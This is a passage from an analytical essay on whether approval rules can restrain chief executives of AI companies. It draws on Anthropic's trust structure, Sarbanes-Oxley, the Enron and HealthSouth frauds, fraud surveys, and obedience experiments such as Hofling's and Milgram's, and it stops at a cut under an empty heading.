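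Whether the trust can survive a determined attempt to remove it depends on who can amend its powers. In 2023 there were three ways, which Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
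- A large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees, and the majority they needed would grow over time.

The third way was a deliberate "failsafe" for shareholders. By October 2026, loops could no longer find it in the charter, which required the trust's consent to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock. It may still have been in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

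The listing will also give employees other than the founders a vote on limited matters, through Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the stock as a tie-breaker on some issues. Mowshowitz (2026) read the full filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

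If that is right, the founders still need other people's consent, which offers some protection. But employees are a weak check on their own chief executive. Management can dismiss them, much of their wealth is probably in the company's shares, and OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with Altman in 2023. A rule that let the founders change the trust only with the trustees' consent would be much stronger, although it would leave no remedy if the trustees became incompetent. Anthropic cites the need for flexibility as a reason for its arrangements, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report.

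### Why lawsuits come late

Officers have legal duties even where no approval rule exists. In a 2023 decision about McDonald's, Laster held that officers, not only directors, owe a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the part of the company they run and report serious warning signs upward. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring sexual harassment. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, so one who learned that staff had released a model without approval and deliberately hid this from the board could breach the duty of oversight.

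The duty is hard to enforce. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. The claim also belongs to the company, so they must usually ask the board to sue or show why the directors could not judge the matter fairly. The court dismissed the case against Fairhurst a few weeks after its ruling on the duty because the shareholders had not met this requirement. He had left McDonald's more than three years earlier.

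Shareholders of a public benefit corporation face a further hurdle if they want to sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. They need 2% of the shares if the company is unlisted, but $2 million worth is enough if it is listed. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports for Anthropic, 2% would be worth $30 billion, so the listing would make such a suit possible for far more shareholders.

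Shareholders must also learn of a breach before they can sue over it. A court can order a company not to release a model, but outsiders seldom know that an approver has refused one. The missing approval for the GPT-4 test in India did not become public until 2024. A judgment that comes after a model's release may deter the next chief executive, but it does not undo the release. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The Moelis pension fund and Elon Musk, in his suit against OpenAI, both lost because they sued too late.

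The protection therefore has to exist before the dispute. In law, an approval rule binds a chief executive or founder only if that person cannot lift it, alone or through people they can remove. On paper, such a rule can bind Altman, because the Foundation's directors do not depend on him for their seats. It seems that one can also bind Amodei, as long as the trust fills its seats and the founders cannot change its powers with their own employees' votes. It cannot bind a founder with 59.9% of the votes and an ordinary board, however strict the company's safety policy is.

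## Financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley and the problem of management override

Accountants have used approval rules to control senior people for much longer than AI companies have. These rules work fairly well on employees who handle money, but a chief executive can often escape them by instructing those employees. Auditors call this *management override*. The term is broader than "override" as used so far, because it also covers bypass and false clearance.

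In July 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* to make the accounts of American listed companies more reliable. A founder with 59.9% of the votes can replace directors who oppose them, but cannot use those votes to exempt the company from the Act.

### Splitting a payment between four people

*Segregation of duties* means dividing a transaction so that no one person can authorize, carry out and record it. Suppose a company receives a $40,000 invoice from a consultant. Four people deal with it:

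- The requester, a marketing manager who hired the consultant, asks the company to pay.
- The approver checks the invoice against the contract and confirms that the consultant did the work.
- The payer sends the money, but only for an approved request.
- The bookkeeper records the payment and compares the company's records with its bank statement every month.

Someone who requested, approved, paid and recorded expenses could invent a consultant, pay themselves $40,000 and record it as marketing advice. If different people do these jobs, a requester who invents a consultant has to deceive the approver. A payer who sends money to a friend leaves a payment on the bank statement that the bookkeeper cannot match to a request. The bookkeeper could hide a theft but cannot move the money.

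Approvers could still collude to steal. *Reporte a las Naciones 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, gives a median loss of $55,000 for frauds with one perpetrator and $324,000 for those with three or more. Part of the gap may exist because large frauds need more people. But a thief who has to recruit colleagues risks asking one who refuses or reports the request.

A chief executive who wants to pay the invented consultant runs much less of that risk. They can tell the approver that the project is confidential and the payment urgent. Once the approver signs, the payer and the bookkeeper see a properly approved request, so the payment goes through on the chief executive's decision alone.

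Most auditors worry less about a chief executive stealing $40,000 than about one who wants the accounts to show a higher profit. *AS 2401* is the American auditing standard on fraud, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Act created to regulate auditors. It notes that managers can order employees to commit fraud or ask for their help, and that fraudulent accounts often involve managers overriding controls that seem to be working. Even a ten-year record of stopping dishonest clerks is therefore weak evidence that a control will stop fraud ordered by senior management.

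### Enron's approval sheets

Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, set up and ran two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that bought assets from Enron and made other deals with it. Enron's board knew this gave him an interest on both sides and agreed to it on the condition that other people reviewed the deals.

In *Report of Investigation*, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) give the fullest account of how those reviews went. All three were Enron directors, and Winokur had chaired the board's Finance Committee, which was supposed to review the deals. They had no power to compel testimony, and Fastow declined to answer most or all of their questions. Still, they criticized the board as well as management, and based much of what they found on Enron's own paperwork.

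The arrangement included several controls that looked strong. Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, and Richard Buy, the chief risk officer, had to review every deal. Fastow told the Finance Committee that Jeffrey Skilling, then president and later chief executive, had to approve them too. Only employees who did not report to Fastow could negotiate for Enron. Staff recorded the approvals on an LJM Deal Approval Sheet, and two board committees reviewed the deals every year.

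Powers and colleagues could not find approval sheets for some deals. Other sheets lacked signatures, and Skilling's was missing from many. Some deals closed before anyone had completed the sheet. The check marks confirming that staff had followed the controls were preprinted, so an approver only had to sign underneath. One question was whether any outsider had advised Enron that the deal was unfair. Staff who had never asked an outsider could truthfully answer "no".

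The approvers also relied on each other. Skilling said that he would sign if Causey and Buy had signed. Causey thought his main job was to check that the right business managers had signed, while Buy thought his was to evaluate Enron's risk. Enron had three senior approvers, but hardly anyone judged whether the deals made sense for the company. Supporters of a single accountable decision-maker worry about this danger, and at Enron they would have been right.

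In at least 13 deals, the people negotiating for Enron reported directly or indirectly to Fastow. One of his subordinates, the treasurer Jeff McMahon, complained to Skilling in March 2000. McMahon's notes for the meeting describe pressure to accept a deal that was not in Enron's interest, and suggest that resisting Fastow reduced people's bonuses. Skilling remembered discussing only McMahon's pay. McMahon soon accepted another job at Enron. The next treasurer, Ben Glisan, designed the first of the Raptors, LJM2's most lucrative set of deals. He also made money from another partnership connected with Fastow. This looks like the replacement of a treasurer who had objected, though McMahon agreed to the move and may have been glad to get away.

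Enron's board committees learned little of this. Their annual reviews took ten to fifteen minutes, and Causey's list of the 1999 deals omitted two of the ten. In May 2000 Fastow told the Finance Committee that LJM2 expected to return 17.95% a year on its investments. In October he showed the partnership's investors a projection of 51%. That month the Finance Committee agreed that the Compensation Committee should review what Fastow earned from the partnerships, but nobody on the board seems to have done so until newspapers took an interest a year later. He had made at least $30 million from them. Some witnesses thought asking about his earnings would have been intrusive. A U.S. Senate report on the board also criticized the directors for asking few questions when they approved the partnerships.

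Completing every form would not have solved the problem, because the forms were meant to ensure that Enron got a fair price, and an approver who checks only the price will not notice that a sale isn't real. Many of the deals had little economic substance. They moved risk from one part of Enron to another to keep losses out of its accounts, which inflated reported earnings by almost $1 billion in about a year.

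In most of these failures, Enron's managers skipped the approvers, misinformed them or got them to sign without much scrutiny. Powers and colleagues do not describe an approver who refused to sign and was then overruled by Fastow. Enron is therefore good evidence that approval rules can become a formality when the person they restrain is powerful, but weak evidence about whether managers would have overruled an approver who firmly refused.

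### What the Act requires at the top

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act never uses the term "segregation of duties," though companies often describe it as a requirement of the Act. The nearest passage, in section 103, requires auditors to evaluate whether a company spends money "only in accordance with authorizations of management and directors." That wording restrains employees more than management, because management's own authorization is enough to satisfy it.

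Segregation of duties comes from control frameworks, which are general guides to designing internal checks. One framework, the US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), lists it among the ways to design control activities. Most listed companies use a similar framework from COSO, a group of accounting and auditing associations. Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers to assess their controls every year, and a company that let one person approve, make and record payments would have trouble defending that assessment.

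What the Act adds is mostly aimed at the people above those controls.

| Section | Main requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 301 | Independent directors on an audit committee choose, pay and oversee the outside auditor | A controlling founder can still choose the directors |
| 302 | The chief executive and finance chief certify each annual and quarterly report and evaluate the controls behind it | They vouch for the report's accuracy only as far as they know |
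| 303 | Officers, directors and people acting on their orders may not coerce or mislead the auditor | Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce it in a civil case |
| 304 | The chief executive and finance chief repay a year's bonuses and profits on share sales if misconduct leads the company to correct its accounts | The SEC can grant exemptions |
| 404 | Management assesses the company's controls every year, and the auditor reports on the assessment | It covers only financial reporting |
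| 806 | The company may not punish an employee for reporting suspected fraud on shareholders | The employee has to bring a complaint |
| 906 | Certifying a false report is a crime | Prosecutors have to prove that the signer knew |

Section 301 requires the auditor to report to the company's audit committee, not to management. The committee's members may not take consulting fees from the company, and they can hire their own lawyers at its expense. These rules address a weakness at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had charged $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships' deals, on top of its ordinary fees. On 5 February 2001, Andersen's partners reportedly met to discuss serious concerns about the deals, but there is no evidence that they mentioned them to Enron's audit committee when they saw it a week later.

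The Act also contains two approval rules. The audit committee must approve in advance any work that the auditor does for the company, so a chief executive can no longer reward a friendly auditor with consulting contracts without the committee's consent. The committee can approve small jobs after they begin if nobody recognized them as consulting at the start, but it must be told promptly and approve them before the audit ends. The second rule requires the audit firm to have another partner, who did not lead the audit, approve the report.

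Certification makes it harder for a chief executive to blame subordinates. Under section 302, the signers must also tell the auditor and the audit committee about any fraud by managers, however small. Section 906 sets maximum penalties of 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine for knowingly certifying a false report, and 20 years and $5 million for doing so willfully. Section 304 can cost a chief executive money even without a crime. The misconduct its text requires need not be the chief executive's own, so chief executives have a reason to care about what the finance department is doing.

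Two sections of the Act concern whistleblowers. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, warned Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals." Lay and Enron's top lawyer asked Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on some of the deals, to review her concerns, and agreed with the firm that it would not question the accounting. The firm concluded that no wider investigation was needed, and Enron filed for bankruptcy less than two months after receiving its written findings. Under the Act, an employee like Watkins can complain anonymously to the audit committee, whose members do not work for the chief executive. Section 806 lets employees fired for reporting fraud seek reinstatement and back pay. They originally had 90 days to file a complaint, but Congress later extended the limit to 180.

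The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not give anyone a veto over a chief executive's business decisions. Apart from its rules on hiring auditors, the Act relies on making misconduct easier to discover and increasing the penalties for it.

### How auditors look for override

Auditors cannot rely on signatures alone as proof of approval. The PCAOB warns that dishonest managers or employees may forge signatures or falsify electronic approvals, and that auditors rarely authenticate such documents and are not specially trained to do so. Several people may also give the auditor the same false explanation. The standard therefore requires some tests in every audit, even if the auditor suspects no one. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* lists them: examining journal entries, reviewing estimates for bias and evaluating the business purpose of significant unusual transactions.

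A journal entry is a single line in the company's books, such as one that moves $2 million from expenses to assets. A manager who wants to report better quarterly results can have someone add a few entries after the quarter's real business is over. The auditor traces each entry back to the person who made it and the evidence for it. This can catch an entry that bypassed the approvers, which a review of approval forms would miss because the entry has no form. Managers can also alter figures without a formal entry while combining the accounts of several subsidiaries, and PCAOB's *Audit Focus* reminds auditors to look for those adjustments too.

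Estimates are harder to check because the correct value isn't known when they are made. Suppose customers owe a company $100 million and its finance staff expect never to collect 5% of it, so the company should record a loss of $5 million. If the chief executive persuades them that 3% is more realistic, the loss falls to $3 million and profit rises by $2 million. All the required signatures are genuine, and 3% may be defensible. A year later, the auditor can compare the estimate with what customers actually paid. One low estimate may be bad luck, but four in a row suggest that somebody kept them low on purpose.

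The test of unusual transactions is aimed at deals like Fastow's. The auditor asks whether the company made the deal for a commercial reason or only to improve its accounts. Enron's approval forms did not include this question.

Auditors also try to be unpredictable, for instance by counting a warehouse's stock without warning, because a manager who knows which items they will check can prepare those items. All of these methods assume that the auditor has access to complete records that managers have not tampered with. The PCAOB accepts that even a properly planned audit may miss a fraud.

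### The HealthSouth acquittal

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification provision. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Finance staff made a very large number of false entries to inflate the figures, keeping many below $5,000 because the auditors did not usually examine smaller amounts.

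All five people who had served as HealthSouth's finance chief pleaded guilty and testified against Scrushy. One of them, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to certifying false accounts, among other offenses. Smith was frightened by the Act, which had been law for about two weeks in August 2002. By his account, he at first refused to sign the new certification that month but gave in under pressure from above.

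Scrushy had also signed, but his defense argued that the finance staff had carried out the fraud, deceived him, and were now blaming him in return for lighter sentences. On 28 June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. In 2009 an Alabama judge in a civil case brought on behalf of shareholders found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The two outcomes are compatible because a civil case requires much less proof than a criminal one.

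Certification was supposed to stop executives from pleading ignorance, but section 906 applies only to those who know the report they sign is false. A chief executive who gives orders orally can still say that the staff acted alone, and jurors may doubt witnesses who have confessed to fraud themselves. Despite Scrushy's acquittal, the provision probably makes many executives ask more questions before they sign, and it may well have contributed to the case against him by frightening his subordinates. But a signature is stronger evidence when a document also proves what the signer had been told.

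The HealthSouth case also suggests that a second signature offers little protection if the second signer depends on the first. The fraud continued under several successive finance chiefs, each of whom could have exposed it.

### Why detected fraud misleads

COSO's *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2010), by Mark Beasley and colleagues, examined 347 cases of alleged accounting fraud at listed companies that the SEC pursued between 1998 and 2007. The SEC named the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 89% of them, up from 83% in the previous decade. These are allegations, and most of the frauds began before Sarbanes-Oxley could have had much effect. The study also compared the companies with similar ones that had no known fraud and found few meaningful differences in the size, composition or meeting schedule of their boards. A board's formal independence therefore seems to be a poor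 guide to whether it can restrain a chief executive.

Surveys of a wider range of frauds have similar findings. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, including theft, corruption and false accounts. The median loss was $475,000 when the perpetrator was an owner or executive and $50,000 when it was an ordinary employee. More than half of the frauds happened because controls were missing or someone overrode them. The previous edition, *2024 report to the nations* (2024), attributed 32% of frauds to a lack of controls and 19% to override.

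Owners and executives committed about 19% of the frauds in that edition too, according to ASIS's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* (2024), but they were not necessarily the ones who overrode the controls, since a shift supervisor can also override a control. The higher loss does not measure the effect of override alone, because executives have access to more money.

The larger problem is that all these figures describe only discovered frauds. Suppose the chief executives of 100 companies would like to falsify the accounts. At 80 of them, the finance staff refuse, or the chief executive expects them to refuse and never asks. At the other 20, the fraud goes ahead, and investigators eventually find eight cases. A researcher who studies those eight sees the controls fail every time, although they worked at 80 of the 100 companies. The eight cases could have looked exactly the same if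 the controls had worked at only ten.

COSO's 89% means that when a large accounting fraud comes to light, the people at the top are usually accused of taking part. It does not measure how often controls fail against chief executives. The sample is also skewed by who investigates. The SEC has limited staff and good reason to pursue senior people, while ACFE gets its cases from its own members, who mostly see frauds that an employer decided to investigate. No dataset includes executives skilled enough to leave no trace.

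ACFE's finding that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioral warning sign has the same weakness. Without knowing how many honest employees show these signs, nobody can tell how useful the signs are.

ACFE also compares organizations that had a particular control with those that did not. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, an accounting firm's summary, reports that losses were 55% lower where managers reviewed their staff's work, 53% lower with continuous data monitoring and 50% lower with surprise audits. Better-run organizations probably have more controls and less fraud anyway, so the controls may not explain the whole difference. Review by managers, the control associated with the largest reduction, is also the least likely to help when the chief executive commits the fraud.

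### Studies with a comparison group

Three academic studies examine what happens before a fraud comes to light. In *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (2011), Feng, Ge, Luo and Shevlin asked whether finance chiefs falsify accounts for their own gain or because the chief executive wants them to. They matched about 75 companies that the SEC had accused of serious manipulation between 1982 and 2005 with similar companies it had not accused.

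Through their shares and options, finance chiefs at the accused companies stood to gain about as much from a higher share price as finance chiefs elsewhere, which suggests that they were not acting for their own gain. They also faced serious consequences when the fraud came out. The chief executives of the accused companies, however, had stronger share incentives than their counterparts and more power within the company. Feng and colleagues concluded that finance chiefs generally gave in to pressure.

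The evidence is indirect because nobody observed the conversations, and the accused companies are only those that were caught. A finance chief who falsifies accounts to please a powerful superior may also expect a promotion, which would not show up in share incentives. But the pattern fits what Smith and the others said about HealthSouth, and experiments in which finance chiefs respond to a superior's request test the same explanation more directly.

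*Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017) used section 404 reports and found that fraud later came to light significantly more often at companies whose auditors had reported a serious weakness in their controls than at companies whose auditors had not. The link came from weaknesses affecting the whole company, such as the attitude of its senior management, and not from faults in the handling of particular accounts.

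Weak controls may give managers an opportunity to commit fraud, or managers who do not care about honest accounts may neglect the controls. If the second explanation is right, requiring another signature is less likely to help. Either way, the reports gave investors advance warning, which has some value even if better controls alone would not have stopped the fraud.

Banks offer a closer comparison with AI companies, because their risk officers try to restrain profitable activities that may go badly wrong. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied just over 70 large American banking groups between 1995 and 2010. They scored each on the standing of its risk managers. The score rose if the chief risk officer was an executive, was among the bank's five best-paid people, and had high pay relative to the chief executive's. It also depended on how experienced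 and active the board's risk committee was.

Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had a lower risk of extreme losses during it, fewer bad loans and better returns. Crisis losses are visible at every bank, so the study does not depend on fraud being detected. But a cautious chief executive may both appoint a strong risk officer and take fewer risks, so the officer may be partly a sign of caution rather than its cause. The study includes a statistical adjustment for this, but a complete adjustment is difficult. Enron also had a chief risk officer, who either did not have or did not take the time to check the deals properly, according to Powers and colleagues.

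For an AI company, the equivalent measures would be whether the head of safety testing is an executive, how their pay compares with that of the head of product, and whether the directors hear from them without the chief executive present. These measures are crude, but outsiders could collect them more easily than records of actual refusals.

### What carries over to AI companies

Some of the auditors' methods would transfer well to AI companies. The test of journal entries works because auditors start from what the company did and then look for the approval. An AI company could use its computer logs to list every model that anyone outside the company had used, with the date of first use. A reviewer would then check that each model was approved before that date. A list that covered Microsoft's logs would have revealed the GPT-4 test in India.

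Tests of estimates would transfer to AI companies too. Before a release, staff could write down how often they expect users to get past the model's safeguards, and a reviewer could compare this with the real rate six months later. OpenAI has acknowledged underestimating what one of its unreleased models could do. One such mistake is understandable in a new field, but if a company's estimates were repeatedly wrong in the direction that allowed an earlier release, its directors would have reason to ask who was influencing the estimates.

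Late detection matters much more for AI models than for financial accounts. An auditor who finds a false entry in February can insist that the company correct its accounts before publishing them, and even after publication the company can issue a correction and sometimes recover money. But an audit the following spring cannot recall copied weights or undo what people have already done with a model.

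The 2025 edition of GAO's standards emphasizes controls that prevent problems over controls that detect them, even though mistakes in ordinary government accounting are easier to correct than the release of a dangerous model. Releasing such a model must be impossible without the required approval.

Certification would also be weaker for AI safety than for financial reporting. Competent accountants can disagree about an estimate, but they share detailed standards for most of what goes into a profit figure. No such standards exist for judging whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a severe risk, in OpenAI's wording, so a chief executive could honestly certify that they do and be wrong.

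It would be better to have the chief executive certify facts: which model the company released and when, who approved it, and whether any approver had refused. The HealthSouth case suggests that approvers should also have to send any refusal to the chief executive and the directors in writing, so that the chief executive could not later claim never to have heard of it. A privacy order against Facebook has already required personal certification outside financial reporting.

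The Act applies in full to only some AI companies. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are listed and have to follow all of it. Anthropic probably became subject to some sections, including the ban on misleading auditors, when it filed to sell shares, because the Act's definition of an "issuer" includes a company whose registration is still pending. The certification requirement starts only when a company begins to file regular reports, and a newly listed company normally has until its second annual report to assess its controls.

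Even at a listed company, these duties concern what investors are told. If an employee reports that the chief executive falsely told shareholders that a safety committee had approved a model, section 806 may well protect the employee, provided the false statement could affect the share price. A colleague who reports that the model is dangerous, when the company has told investors nothing untrue about it, would need protection from some other law. The Act does not require the audit committee to read the colleague's complaint, or the chief executive to certify anything before releasing the model.

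## Experiments and surveys on refusing a superior

All five of HealthSouth's finance chiefs took part in its fraud, but a court case about one fraud is little evidence of how often people in their position refuse. Experimenters can put the same improper request to many people and count the refusals. Their results vary widely. In one hospital experiment, 21 of 22 nurses complied with a dangerous order, and in a later one only 2 of 18 did. A company designing an approval rule can learn more from the differences between such experiments than from any single rate of obedience.

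### Nurses and a doctor on the telephone

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment conducted on real hospital wards. A man telephoned each nurse, claimed to be a doctor the nurse had never met, and asked the nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he would sign the order later. The researchers had invented the drug and put a bottle of it in the ward's cabinet, labeled with a daily maximum of 10 milligrams. Astroten was not on the hospital's approved list, and the rules forbade nurses to give a drug in these circumstances. Of the 22 nurses, 21 would have given it.

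This closely resembles a bypass of an approval rule because the caller promised to sign later. He was also an impostor, and his claim to be a doctor was enough to get compliance.

According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose and assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, while the others never noticed it. Nurses who defer to the doctor need support in refusing, but that won't help those who don't read the label, who need a procedure that makes them read it. Enron's approvers, who signed beneath preprinted check marks, had at least the problem of not checking what they signed.

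Hofling's study also compared what nurses did with what others wrote that they would do, according to JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos. Nearly all who answered in writing said they would refuse. A company therefore learns very little by asking its head of safety testing whether they would stand up to the chief executive.

In 1977 S. G. Rank and C. K. Jacobson repeated the experiment. This time the nurses knew both the drug, a common sedative called Valium, and the doctor whose name the caller gave. They could also talk to their colleagues before acting. Only 2 of the 18 nurses obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision notes.

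The gap between 21 of 22 and 2 of 18 is much too large to be chance, but Rank and Jacobson changed too many things at once to show which of them mattered. Knowledge and consultation are both plausible causes. As Simply Psychology points out, a nurse who knows what too much Valium does can give the doctor a reason for refusing. The doctor's familiar name is a less likely cause, since it should have made the order more convincing, although people may find it easier to question someone they know. Nurses may also have become more assertive in the eleven years between the studies.

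When Mira Murati doubted what Altman had told her about GPT-4 Turbo, she knew the review process and could ask Jason Kwon. A company can give its approvers the same advantages by sending them the test results several days before they must decide and letting them discuss the results with each other. If the chief executive asks each approver separately for a signature within the hour, the approvers are in much the same position as Hofling's nurses.

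### When two colleagues refuse first

The best-known experiments on obedience are those of the psychologist Stanley Milgram at Yale in 1961 and 1962. Milgram told each participant that they would act as the "teacher" in a study of memory. Whenever the "learner" gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches, each of which supposedly gave the learner a stronger electric shock than the last. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If a teacher hesitated, an experimenter in the room told them to continue. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version to be reported, in which 26 of 40 participants continued to the strongest shock.

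Milgram ran more than twenty versions of his experiment. The one most relevant to approval rules, described in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), had three teachers. Two were actors who refused to continue partway through, and the experimenter then urged the real participant to carry on without them. Only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) later checked the results of all the versions against Milgram's handwritten records. Several other versions also resemble situations that approvers face.

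| What happened | Participants who went to the maximum |
|---|---|
| The participant was the only teacher, and the experimenter gave the orders | 25 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refused first | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| The participant read out the questions while a fellow teacher gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 |
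| The experimenter left the room after explaining the task | 9 of 40 |
| Three teachers each proposed a shock, and the weakest proposal counted | 7 of 40 |

After accounting for the other differences between versions, Haslam and colleagues found that peers who refused greatly reduced obedience, while peers who urged obedience increased it only slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance. This suggests that approvers should be able to see one another's refusals. If the head of security tells only the chief executive that a model is unsafe, the head of safety testing has to decide whether to refuse without knowing that a colleague already has. The finding also means that approvers' decisions are not independent, which matters when calculating how much protection a second or third approver adds.

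In the last row of the table, each teacher had something close to a veto. The weakest proposal counted, so any one of the three could keep the shock from increasing. The two actors always proposed a stronger shock, yet 33 of the 40 participants held it below the maximum. However, the experimenter in this version did not tell anyone to increase the shock, so participants were blocking their equals, which is easier than blocking a chief executive who has announced a release date.

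Participants who only read out the questions while somebody else pressed the switch were the most obedient. They could regard the shocks as the other person's doing. An approver may think the same way if the signature seems like a formality before someone else's decision. At Enron, for example, Jeffrey Skilling's practice was to sign if two other executives had signed. Telling each approver that the release cannot happen without their signature would make this excuse harder to use.

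Many of Milgram's participants doubted that the shocks were real, and recordings show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than the published procedure allowed. Each version of the experiment had only 20 or 40 participants. Most of these problems can't explain a drop as large as the one from 25 to 4, but they may explain smaller differences in the table.

The experimenter also had no power over the participants' lives outside the room. They could walk out and never see him again, whereas an approver who refuses a chief executive still has to work for that person the next day. Milgram measured how far people obey someone who seems to be in charge, but not how that person's power to dismiss them would affect their obedience.

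Researchers still use versions of Milgram's method. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) addresses participants' disbelief by using real shocks and telling them the truth about the procedure. It proposes testing the influence of a supportive group, which would be a useful check on Milgram's result with two refusing colleagues. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) reports that people who had taught the learner could be less obedient than people who only examined them. It also mentions an older explanation for Milgram's results, that participants came expecting a memory test and were taken by surprise. Approvers at an AI company can avoid surprise because they know roughly what the chief executive will one day ask. They could write down in advance which test results would make them refuse.

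### Auditors and finance chiefs

Business experiments use less dramatic requests. Lord and DeZoort (2001), in *The impact of commitment and moral reasoning on auditors' responses to social influence pressure*, gave auditors a written case about a company whose accounts contained a serious error. The auditors were more willing to sign off on the wrong figure when a superior had told them to.

Other studies had similar results. Among 92 trainee accountants in Indonesia, pressure from a superior and pressure from colleagues both increased willingness to sign, and skill at moral reasoning made no difference. In an experiment where 168 American management accountants had to decide about an improper tax deduction, pressure from above had a particularly strong effect, while the amount of money involved had no significant effect. These results suggest that choosing people of good character as approvers,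 though sensible, is not enough.

*The effect of CEO social influence pressure on CFO financial reporting decisions* (Bishop, DeZoort and Hermanson, 2014) is the closest experiment to a chief executive asking an approver for consent. In it, 69 finance chiefs of public companies each read a case about a company close to missing its profit target and decided how much to adjust the value of its unsold inventory. They then had a chance to revise their figure. One group heard nothing from the chief executive, a second received a request to change the figure, and a third received an order.

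Both the request and the order made the finance chiefs significantly more willing to move their figure in the direction the chief executive wanted. This shows that a chief executive can influence a finance chief without giving an order. Bishop and colleagues found no significant difference between the request and the order, but this does not prove that asking works as well as ordering, because with only about 23 people in each group they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

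The finance chiefs who received a request changed their figures but did not report feeling more pressure than those who received none. Kennesaw State University's *Three Coles DBA Students Examine Key Corporate Governance Issues* (2017), which summarizes the version of the study published that year, suggests that asking may therefore be an especially dangerous form of pressure. A board that asks its approvers whether anyone has pressured them could get an honest "no" from people who have changed their minds to suit the chief executive.

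The researchers could detect the change because they had a record of each finance chief's first figure. A company could copy this by having approvers record a provisional decision, with reasons, before they talk to the chief executive. Approvers should still be free to change their minds, since the chief executive may have a good argument. But a director who reads the file could see, for example, that the head of safety testing opposed a release on Monday and approved it on Wednesday, and could ask why.

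Finance chiefs with more accounting experience were less likely to revise their figures. This fits the experiment with Valium, in which nurses who knew the drug mostly refused. The finding on experience is weaker evidence than the effect of the request, because the researchers could not assign experience at random, and experienced finance chiefs may also be older, richer or closer to retirement. Still, both results favor choosing approvers for their ability to judge the tests themselves rather than for their rank.

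Because all of these cases were hypothetical, no finance chief could lose a job by refusing or go to prison by agreeing. The absence of these two risks probably distorts the results in opposite directions. Studies of actual fraud cases also suggest that finance chiefs give in to pressure from chief executives, which makes the experiments harder to dismiss as artificial. *The Impact of Authority on Reporting Behavior, Rationalization and Affect* (Mayhew and Murphy, 2014) cites the telecommunications company WorldCom, where the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, testified about what the chief executive, Bernie Ebbers, had told him to do.

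### What finance chiefs admit

Researchers can survey executives about real companies, but the answers depend on what people notice, remember and are willing to admit. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 nurses about the last time they had obeyed or defied a doctor's order that they thought could harm a patient. A nurse who had given an overdose without noticing it, as many of Hofling's nurses would have done, could not have reported it.

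Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013) ran the largest of the surveys of finance chiefs, reported in *Earnings Quality*. In late 2011 they emailed about 10,300 finance executives and received 558 replies, 169 of them from people who said they worked at public companies. They asked why companies use the discretion in accounting rules to misrepresent their performance. Of the respondents, 91% cited pressure from inside the company to meet profit targets, and 80% cited senior managers' wish to avoid damage to their careers.

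The survey behind the 91% asked about "companies in general," because the researchers expected people to be reluctant to admit their own misconduct. It also excluded fraud and did not ask who inside the company applied the pressure. The 91% is therefore not the proportion of finance chiefs whose own chief executive had pressed them to mislead investors. Only 5.4% of the people invited replied. The researchers estimate that the response rate would be about 15% if they excluded addresses that never responded to surveys, but even then the people who replied could differ considerably from those who did not.

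On average, the respondents estimated that about 18% of companies misrepresent their performance in a given year. Their estimates varied widely, so the figure is better evidence that finance chiefs consider the practice common than of how common it is.

The researchers also interviewed 12 finance chiefs. One said that several figures for a company's reported profit are defensible, so the executives sit down and ask, "where do we want the number to be within that range?" Nobody in this account gives an order or refuses one. The question of whether a model's safeguards are good enough also has a range of defensible answers, and a chief executive who takes part in that discussion may never need to override anybody.

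### People who depend on the chief executive

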